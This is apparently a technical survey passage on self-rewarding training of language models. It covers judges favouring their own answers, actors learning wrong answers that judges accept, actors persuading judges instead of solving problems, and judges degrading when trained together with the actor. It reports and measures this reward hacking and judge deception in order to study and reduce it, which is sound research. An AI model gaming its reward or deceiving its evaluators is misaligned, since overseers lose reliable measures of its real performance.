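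$$T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\big],$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for the first answer over the reference $o_R$, $o_J$ is the judge's own answer and $o_K$ is the other model's. If a judge backs its own bad answers 50% of the time and other models' bad answers 45% of the time, only 5 points count as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, using 37,448 comparisons, and found that only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control. The results behind this average varied widely.

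| Judge and task | Backs its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The first row reuses the data behind the DBG score of 41.7 points, and the excess disappears, as it should if the smallest Qwen model was guessing. In the last row, which follows the set-up of Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries. But the two large open models still show more than a third of their raw bias. These results come from only 20 and 58 failed examples, though both are statistically significant.

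One objection is that some wrong answers may be easier to reject than others. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with control answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, and with models of similar overall ability, and got similar but noisier results. The objection still applies to summaries and open-ended prompts, because other language models judged which of those answers were "inferior".

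Neither of the two later studies above reruns this test, but both contain evidence that guessing can't explain everything. Random errors pull a judge's verdicts towards 50%, but not past it. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the other judges gave Gemma's answers 45.9% support, while the Gemma judge gave them 54.3%. Adding human quality labels to the analysis also left the family effect unchanged. The results for the eight medical judges are harder to interpret. Random ranking would move a model's own answers towards the middle of the list, which helps weak models and hurts strong ones, yet all eight gained. However, a strong model that judges better than the rest would also rank its own good answers higher than they do, so differences in accuracy may account for part of the 1.22-place gain.

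I think that earlier work overstated self-preference, especially for small models, but that some strong models still show a substantial amount. The dispute matters less for a self-rewarding loop than for a leaderboard. If a judge backs a wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake while judging, the loop trains on that answer just as it would if the judge favoured the answer for being its own. The remedy does depend on the cause, because hiding who wrote an answer doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem, whereas a reference solution might.

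### Self-preference under explicit rubrics

A developer might hope to prevent favouritism by replacing a general verdict with a list of yes-or-no requirements. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular unit test. For each of 12 judges, they divided the judge's false-positive rate on its own outputs by its average rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a judge that is equally lenient with all models gets a 1.

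On the instruction-following test, 11 of the 12 ratios exceeded 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only a few. On the programming test, most ratios were significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 and GPT-5 a ratio of 20, while Qwen3-235B had a ratio of 0.83, which was not significantly different from 1.

GPT-5's ratio needs careful interpretation. Since 97% of its verdicts on the programming test were right, its false-positive rate on other models' code must have been very low, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio. Accepting 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' would be enough. The tests that GPT-5's code fails are also likely to be hard, so the sceptics' objection applies here too, although Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for difficulty. Still, a judge can be accurate overall and make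 most of its mistakes on its own work, which is the only work it grades in a self-rewarding loop.

Rubrics did reduce self-preference compared with asking for the better of two answers, the format that produced by far the most. Direct scoring reduced it about as much. With subjective criteria, the bias moved models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy. This is a problem for self-rewarding, since the subjective criteria for essays and advice are the reason those tasks need judges.

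### What might cause it

#### Recognizing one's own text

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from others' with better than chance accuracy, without special training. To test whether this ability causes self-preference, they fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognizing their own text, and self-preference rose or fell accordingly. The fine-tuned models slightly preferred the summaries they had written before fine-tuning, which is evidence against the explanation that self-preference changed because fine-tuning had improved the summaries.

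This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes a proposed cause inside the model and measures the effect. But fine-tuning a model to recognize its own text can alter its judging in other ways, and the self-preference that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed on these summary tasks disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues added their control.

#### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word. Ansari and colleagues report that the 2024 study found judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than human evaluators did. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, so it would favour them even if it did not recognise them as its own.

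Awuni and colleagues tested the familiarity explanation across model families. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token (a word or part of one) to text from their own family as to text from others. Including this difference in the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. The result is a correlation and some of the family effect remained, but it is the best quantitative support for the familiarity explanation so far.

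#### Shared style and training data

In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of two Llama models in a single style. The smaller model's DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 and the larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting changes both style and predictability, so the familiarity account could also explain the result. The same study found that training two different models on the same data reduced the bias of both, presumably because their answers became more alike. But Awuni and colleagues found that overall similarity between texts, measured with a standard embedding model, didn't predict a judge's preferences. If style matters, the effect may come from details that this measure misses, like formatting or hedging.

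#### Being told who wrote it

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without differences in wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But when the judges weren't told which model had made the choices, self-preference disappeared after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that each gave at least 81% of their ratings as one of two neighbouring scores.

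When the team then added labels, calling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had chosen it. True authorship had no detectable effect. Six of the ten judges both raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. When the judges rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the label had a smaller effect, raising the overall score by 0.20 points, and it lowered the score for feasibility.

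Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as the cause. The result shows that a label can produce self-preference on its own, but it is a weak test of familiarity with wording, because every model chose from the same sentences. The form of the label may also matter. When Ansari and colleagues attached real model names to the medical answers, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Most self-rewarding loops don't identify an answer's author to the judge, but critique loops often present a draft as the model's own work. Xu and colleagues saw bias grow from round to round in critique loops.

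### Correcting a judge as it scores

Several methods reduce self-preference without retraining the judge. Yang and colleagues had the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This cut the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) reduced models' preference for their own résumés over human-written ones by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin or by adding votes from smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own text.

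Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control and found that the benefit was inconsistent, with some Qwen models favouring themselves more when they reasoned first.

Other methods use a panel of judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus. Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. If most of the panel shares a bias, such as one towards long answers, that bias remains in the consensus. Pombal and colleagues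 likewise found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Using a panel also gives up the main convenience of self-rewarding, which is needing no other judge.

A more direct approach is to adjust the judge's internal activations while it scores. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes an adjustment that prevented unjustified self-preference in up to 97% of cases but made the judge unstable when its own answer was better. Any correction that marks down the judge's own answers risks the same problem, which matters in a self-rewarding loop because training depends on the judge recognizing the actor's best answers.

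### What is left of the bias inside a loop

All of these experiments compare a judge's answers with someone else's. In a standard self-rewarding loop there is no one else, since every candidate comes from the current model. Write the judge's score for answer $y$ as

$$S(y) = q(y) + b + c\,t(y),$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b$ is a bonus for any answer of the judge's own, and $t$ measures how typical the answer is of the model, with weight $c$. Like uniform leniency, $b$ cancels within a prompt as long as the scores stay below the ceiling.

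The typicality term doesn't cancel. Suppose an unusual answer deserves 4.0 and a typical one deserves 3.8. If the judge adds a uniform bonus of 0.5 to both and another 0.3 for typicality, the scores become 4.5 and 4.6, so the judge picks the worse answer and the actor learns from that choice.

The uniform bonus still does harm, as leniency does, when a loop uses a pass mark or a verdict of right or wrong. It also matters when candidates come from different models. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, for example, the losing answer can come from the initial model. A judge that favours the current model's answers would pick the initial model's answer as the loser more often than it should.

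Over many rounds, a preference for typical answers can narrow what the model writes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which the reward is the log-probability of the answer under the current model. Under the objective behind DPO, the ideal update multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With this reward and $\beta$ set to 1 for simplicity, the update squares each probability before rescaling. Three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% move to 78%, 20% and 2% after one round, and the first reaches 94% after two. This narrowing helps if the 60% answer was the best of the three, but if the 10% answer was the best, the model now almost never gives it.

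A judge that writes out a verdict against criteria is far from this extreme, and it is unclear how large $c$ is for such a judge. The likelihood result of Awuni and colleagues makes a positive value plausible, but they compared texts from different families, so their result doesn't establish whether a judge favours the more predictable of two answers it wrote itself.

There also appear to be no published measurements of whether self-preference grows, shrinks or stays the same across the iterations of a self-rewarding loop. The closest is the check by Chu and colleagues, who had an outside model review J-Zero's preference labels at every iteration. That check tests whether the labels are right, not whether the judge treats its own answers differently from others'.

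A developer could measure self-preference without much difficulty by having the current judge, at each iteration, score the current actor's answers alongside outside models' answers that human raters or an answer key rate as equally good. Comparing saved checkpoints takes less work but gives only a hint. In the invented table at the start, where old and new judges score old and new answers, the old judge prefers the new answers by 0.5 points and the new judge by 0.7. The extra 0.2 could mean that each version favours its own writing, or that the new judge is better at recognising a real improvement. If human raters put the improvement at 0.4, as in the first version of that example, the new judge is further from their rating than the old one, which makes favouritism the more likely explanation.

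## How the actor finds wrong answers the judge accepts

A judge can have a self-preference bias before training starts, whereas exploitation develops during training and can happen even if the judge never changes. Experimenters therefore study exploitation by freezing the judge or by rescoring the actor's answers with a saved copy of the judge.

### A 94% pass rate with 20% of the answers right

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran a self-rewarding loop on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each iteration, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems. The same model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. One passing and one failing answer to the same problem formed a preference pair for DPO. Zhou ran two iterations with each of three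 random seeds and measured accuracy against an answer key that the loop never used.

The actor had to return only a final answer and a short trace, with its reasoning mode turned off. Zhou chose this restriction to keep accuracy low, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to accept.

On the 1,319 test problems, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou extended the runs to five iterations, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still barely moved.

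The judge's weights were changing too, which could have caused some of this rise. Zhou therefore had the frozen starting judge score the actor's wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 problems. This judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. In the same test, the rate rose from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The actor gave about as many wrong answers as before, but the same judge accepted more of them.

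The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so longer answers don't explain this result. The later answers were cleanly laid out and contained arithmetic errors.

### How much room the judge's errors leave

The gap between the pass rate and accuracy depends on three quantities. Let $a$ be the actor's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate, and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The pass rate $p$ adds up the right answers that pass and the wrong answers that pass:

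$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am.$$

Before training, accuracy was 0.209 and the false-positive rate was 0.651. The judge accepted 96.4% of right answers, so $m$ was 0.036. Right answers contributed 0.209 × 0.964, or 0.201, to the pass rate, and wrong answers contributed 0.791 × 0.651, or 0.515. These add up to 0.716, the pass rate Zhou measured. The judge overstated accuracy by about 51 points before training, and training added another 23.

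The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, so $f$ is 1 and $m$ is 0. It then equals $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. Any judge satisfies this bound because a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments do show how close an actor can get to it.

| Setting | Accuracy at the start | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
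| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B model, written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

A small gap doesn't prove the judge is reliable. In the setting with written reasoning, which Zhou ran with only one seed, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The gap was small mainly because the actor made few mistakes. If a developer ran the same loop on problems the actor usually fails, the gap could become large again.

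### Other rewards, other judges and other seeds

To test whether DPO caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training using an answer key to choose the pairs. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. In the matching run, where the judge chose the pairs, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation. It is less clear that the reward kept accuracy flat, since accuracy rose little in this restricted format even with the answer key.

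Judges not used in training also accepted the actor's new mistakes. In this table, discrimination is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Discrimination, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% → 90.6% | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.377 → 0.165 |
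| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 0.311 → 0.086 |

These figures come from the seed with the smallest effect. Averaged over three seeds, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 43.6% to 65.1%.

If the three judges on the panel made independent errors, all of them would accept a wrong answer about 47% of the time (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, nearly as many as the Llama judge alone, because the judges tended to miss the same mistakes. Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, without changing accuracy. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

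The actor can find wrong answers the judge accepts even without training. In a programming test, Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each problem and pick the one it judged best. When the model had only one program to judge, the rate at which it accepted programs was 20 points higher than the rate at which they passed the unit tests. The gap was 59 points when it could choose from 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

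The actor exploited the judge in some runs but not others. Zhou repeated the mathematics loop with five seeds, using Gemma-3-12B as both actor and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed near 24%, and the judge's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, the pass rate fell from 65% to 60% in one and 64% in the other, and the judge accepted no more wrong answers than before. Only the random seed differed, so one run without exploitation is weak evidence that a loop is safe.

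### Making the judge commit to an answer

Zheng and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 could solve a problem on its own and still accept a wrong solution to it. To address this weakness, Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained actor's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted a pass only if its answer matched the actor's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the actor's answer throughout.

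Hiding the candidate altogether worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after, along with 97% of right answers.

Under this rule, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge arrives at the same wrong answer. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the judge's error rate on the problems the actor got wrong. The judge solved about 93% of the problems, which put the limit near 7%. When Zhou used the hidden-candidate version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds. This prevented the inflation, but the actor's accuracy stayed flat.

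Zhou concludes that seeing a candidate answer biases the judge towards it. That is plausible, but the two prompts also differ in their pass rule, since one uses the judge's score and the other checks whether the candidate matches the judge's own answer. The experiment also gave the judge an unusual advantage. The same model solved 21% of problems as an actor, in the restricted format, and 93% as a judge. In an ordinary loop, both roles can reason equally well, so the judge will often fail on the same problems as the actor. If the model makes the same mistake in both roles, the answers will match and the judge will accept the wrong answer.

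Committing first can therefore backfire when the judge is weak. In the programming test, it cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge choosing among 16 programs, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that can be matched, as when correct solutions to a word problem end in the same number. Two good essays may have almost no sentences in common, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

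### Twelve pairings of actor and frozen judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared judges that stayed frozen throughout training. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 actors, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO. Unlike Zhou's actors, they wrote out full solutions. They started with 33% and 61% accuracy on 200 held-out problems. Eight judges from four model families each output "Yes" or "No" for whether a solution was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly the output favored "Yes". Wang tested twelve of the possible actor-judge pairings.

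In all eleven pairings where Wang logged acceptance, the judge accepted more held-out answers after training. But average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 3.7 points, about the size of the measurement error, at any checkpoint in any of the twelve pairings, and it collapsed with weak judges. Results for the smaller actor are below, with each judge's AUC, the chance that it initially scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

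| Frozen judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start and steps 101–150 | Actor's accuracy, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
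| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges were fooled less deeply. Wang measured depth as the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. For the Qwen2.5-7B judge, that is (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.37. Over the twelve pairings, the correlation between depth and AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge did better, but size alone did not predict depth well across families. Against the smaller actor, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

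Even the strongest of these judges, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted a solution with an addition error. In the problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter actor correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82. Every step before the addition is right, so a judge that doesn't redo it has little reason to reject the solution.

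Wang also trained both actors with an answer key. The larger one gained 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains its lack of progress elsewhere. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under a good judge may only mean that the training was too short. Short training doesn't explain its collapse under weak judges, because it finished at 32% with the answer key.

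A developer watching accuracy during training could have missed all this, because in eleven pairings the accuracy of the answers sampled for training rose at first. Wang checked four of these rises and found that they came mostly from the actor giving its most likely answer more often. In one of the four, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points, while the accuracy of the actor's most likely answers rose by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

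Wang's results also limit Zhou's finding that different judges share the same blind spots. Wrong answers that fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled the stronger Qwen judges sometimes fooled it too. An actor paired with a weak judge may end up making mistakes that a second judge would catch.

Wang's actors had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on one kind of problem, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The judges had to answer without reasoning, and Wang did not test having them commit to an answer before judging.

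### Which faults the actor finds

An actor can learn to exploit a fault in the judge only if it sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses this to predict which flaws an actor will exploit first, multiplying how often the starting actor produces a flawed kind of answer by how often the judge accepts it. If an actor writes 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about once. The actor should therefore exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is more likely to accept an answer with the rarer one.

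Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in 12 of their 36 main runs, and the flaw with the highest product came first in all 12. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted the right flaw in only 6 of them. The researchers had deliberately trained the flaws into the actor, and their judges could see a reference answer, so the experiment tests the mechanism but doesn't show how common exploitation is.

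All 12 cases involved hard problems. The actor gets more of these wrong, which gives the judge more wrong answers to accept by mistake, and GRPO gives each accepted answer more weight when few are accepted. In a group of eight answers, an accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only one accepted, compared with about 0.6 if six are accepted.

How far an exploit spreads to new questions depends on the task. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or admit that they didn't know. On training questions, a fixed judge accepted its own actor's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because a memorized wrong fact is useful for just one question.

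A judge that wrongly rejects a whole category of answers can train the actor to stop giving them. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. A Llama actor trained on its verdicts then replied "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about such capitals, although it could answer them before training. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, the actor still gave the right answer 94% of the time. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the problem, because the judges shared the bias against these answers.

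The form of an answer also carried over to new questions. A convincing way of laying out a calculation works for any sum, which may explain why Zhou's actors fooled the judge on test problems they had never seen.

### Larger models and stronger judges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found exploitation in a much more capable actor, a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the actor's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The actor solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

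Training on the judge's reward raised the actor's accuracy to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for an actor trained with an answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, as the actor learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. The judge's written checks became shorter and more superficial. Its weights were frozen, so the change came from the answers it was reading. Weakening the judge further made the decline start sooner.

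Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed high for much longer. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics and expect persuasive errors to be harder to catch when a question has no definite answer.

A strong enough judge can apparently avoid the problem, at least for a while. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a frozen 27-billion-parameter judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter actor on mathematics problems. The actor's accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps.

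When the actor trained on problems it mostly failed, the judge accepted a steady 9–10% of wrong answers. The actor reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when it trained with the answer key on the same problems. FuturixAI ran each reward only once and was testing its own judge. That judge was also sixteen times larger than the actor, which can't happen in a self-rewarding loop because the actor and judge are the same model.

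### Tasks without an answer key

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers have to use stronger judges instead, which makes the evidence less certain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter actor on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and a fixed judge decided which ones an answer met. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

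With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Actors with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as marking a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part.

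Scores on the HealthBench medical test support the panel's verdict. Under the weak judge, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while under the strong judge they were still rising at the end.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made exploitation easier to identify by adding a known bias to a fixed judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight settings, the biased score kept rising while the score without the added bias stalled or fell. In the other two, the actor did not exploit the bias, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded behavior by chance, which fits the prediction of Lyu and colleagues.

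A rising score from a stronger outside judge can also mean that the actor has learned to deceive that judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that actors trained by judges that reason before scoring wrote outputs that deceived both those judges and a stronger reference judge, earning high marks from both.

Even accurate judging doesn't help if the criteria leave something out. After training the actor with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had frontier models compare its answers with the starting model's. Models that used the criteria preferred the trained actor's answers, but those that judged overall quality without the criteria preferred the starting model's, because the trained actor covered more points but was less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

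## How training changes the judge itself

When the same weights produce and judge the answers, training also changes the judge, which can add to the damage from answers that exploit the judge's flaws. Researchers have measured the two effects separately in an image generator, but apparently not yet in a language model.

### How a lesson about answers reaches the verdicts

Judge rewriting happens even with a stop-gradient, the usual arrangement in which training treats the reward as a plain number. To see why, suppose an answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ earns an advantage $A$, and the learning rate is $\eta$. The update shifts the weights by $\eta A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$. If the shift is small, the score $J(y)$ that the judge gives to some other answer $y$ changes by about

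$$\Delta J(y) \approx \eta A\;\nabla_\theta J(y)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

The first gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the score of $y$, and the second is the direction that makes $y'$ more likely. When $A$ is positive, training on $y'$ raises the score of $y$ if the two directions partly align and lowers it if they partly oppose each other. The score stays the same only if the directions are at right angles, which the training does not ensure.

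Suppose a single weight $w$ makes the actor write more confidently and also adds $w/2$ points to the judge's score for any confident answer. In one batch, the confident answers happen to be the correct ones, so training raises $w$ by 0.4. The judge now scores all confident answers 0.2 points higher, including the wrong ones.

Such side effects occur in text models even when the reward is reliable. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems, using an answer key to determine the reward and no training in judging. They then had each model judge solutions written by a different model. Judging accuracy barely changed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (45.6% to 46.0%), fell for the 3-billion one (59.8% to 55.2%) and rose for the 7-billion one (64.5% to 68.8%). Some of this may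 be variation between runs, but the lack of a consistent direction is what we would expect from the formula.

Training a model to judge can also improve its answers. When the same team trained the models only to judge, the models solved about as many problems as those trained only to solve them. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 29.5% over six benchmarks after training in judging and 28.5% after training in answering. Yuan and colleagues had found that learning to judge barely changed how well their model answered, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the training.

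### Two runs that differ only in the judge

Measuring the harm done by a changing judge requires two runs that differ only in whether the judge changes. Chen and Pan set up this comparison in Scale-RAE, an image generator that combines a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 2.4-billion-parameter network that produces the image. The language model also acts as the judge. It reads the prompt and the image in compressed form, and the reward is how strongly it favours answering "Yes" when asked whether they match.

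Both runs trained the same adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the generator, and left its original weights unchanged. In the shared run, the judge used the language model with its adapter, so it changed whenever the actor did. In the frozen run, the judge used the language model without the adapter, so it stayed the same.

Chen and Pan repeated the comparison with a second kind of self-reward, which adds noise to a finished picture and scores how well the model can predict how to remove it. That reward measures the model's confidence, not whether the picture fits the prompt. It served as a control to test whether any loop of this kind damages the generator. They ran each of the four combinations with five random seeds.

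The external checks were the panel of three image scorers and two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, which measure how well pictures follow prompts. The fixed probe had 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad picture.

| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval, in points | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| Change in DPG-Bench, in points | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| Rise in self-score minus change in panel score, median of five seeds | 2.31 | 6.24 |
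| The same, lowest and highest seed | 1.93 to 2.99 | 4.85 to 6.51 |
| Judge's AUC on the fixed probe (0.812 at the start) | 0.812 | 0.630 |
| Change in GenEval with the confidence reward | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The third and fourth rows are in standard deviations of the untrained model's scores. Each of the five shared runs had a larger gap than any of the five frozen runs, which would happen by chance one time in 252.

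An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, so the shared judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Its AUC ended between 0.610 and 0.669 in every seed. Its AUC was lowest, at 0.585, on near misses, which were bad pictures that weakly matched the prompt. This is direct evidence that training the actor made the judge worse at judging.

Most of the loss on the GenEval benchmark also occurred with a frozen judge, so exploitation accounts for it. Sharing added 1.8 points to the loss, which is small given that comparable runs in the study have a standard error of about one point. The pictures still looked normal, but a cat that should have been facing the window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

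With the confidence reward, GenEval scores hardly changed under either judge, although the pictures became much less varied. So whether a closed loop ruins the generator's ability to follow prompts depends partly on the kind of judgment it rewards.

### How closely the judge follows the actor

In a further set of runs, Chen and Pan varied how closely the judge's weights followed the actor's.

| Judge's weights | Loss of AUC on the probe | Extra gap between self-score and panel | Change in panel score |
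|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the actor's | 0.18 | 3.42 | −1.19 |
| Slow-moving average of the actor's | 0.12 | 1.96 | −0.83 |
| Same for 250 steps, then locked | 0.056 | 0.37 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | 0 | −0.01 | −0.58 |

The more closely the judge followed the actor, the more of its ranking ability it lost. This pattern makes it hard to attribute the loss to a quirk of the fully shared set-up.

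The table also gives some evidence about leniency, which the AUC doesn't measure. The gap between self-score and panel score widened by 3.4 standard deviations more with the shared judge than with the frozen judge, but the panel's scores fell by only about 0.6 more. The two columns use slightly different scales, but most of the extra gap must come from higher self-scores. So besides getting worse at ranking, the shared judge probably became more lenient toward the pictures the actor was now making. Its average score on the fixed probe would have tested this more directly, but Chen and Pan report only how well it ranked those pictures.

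### The frozen judge falls behind

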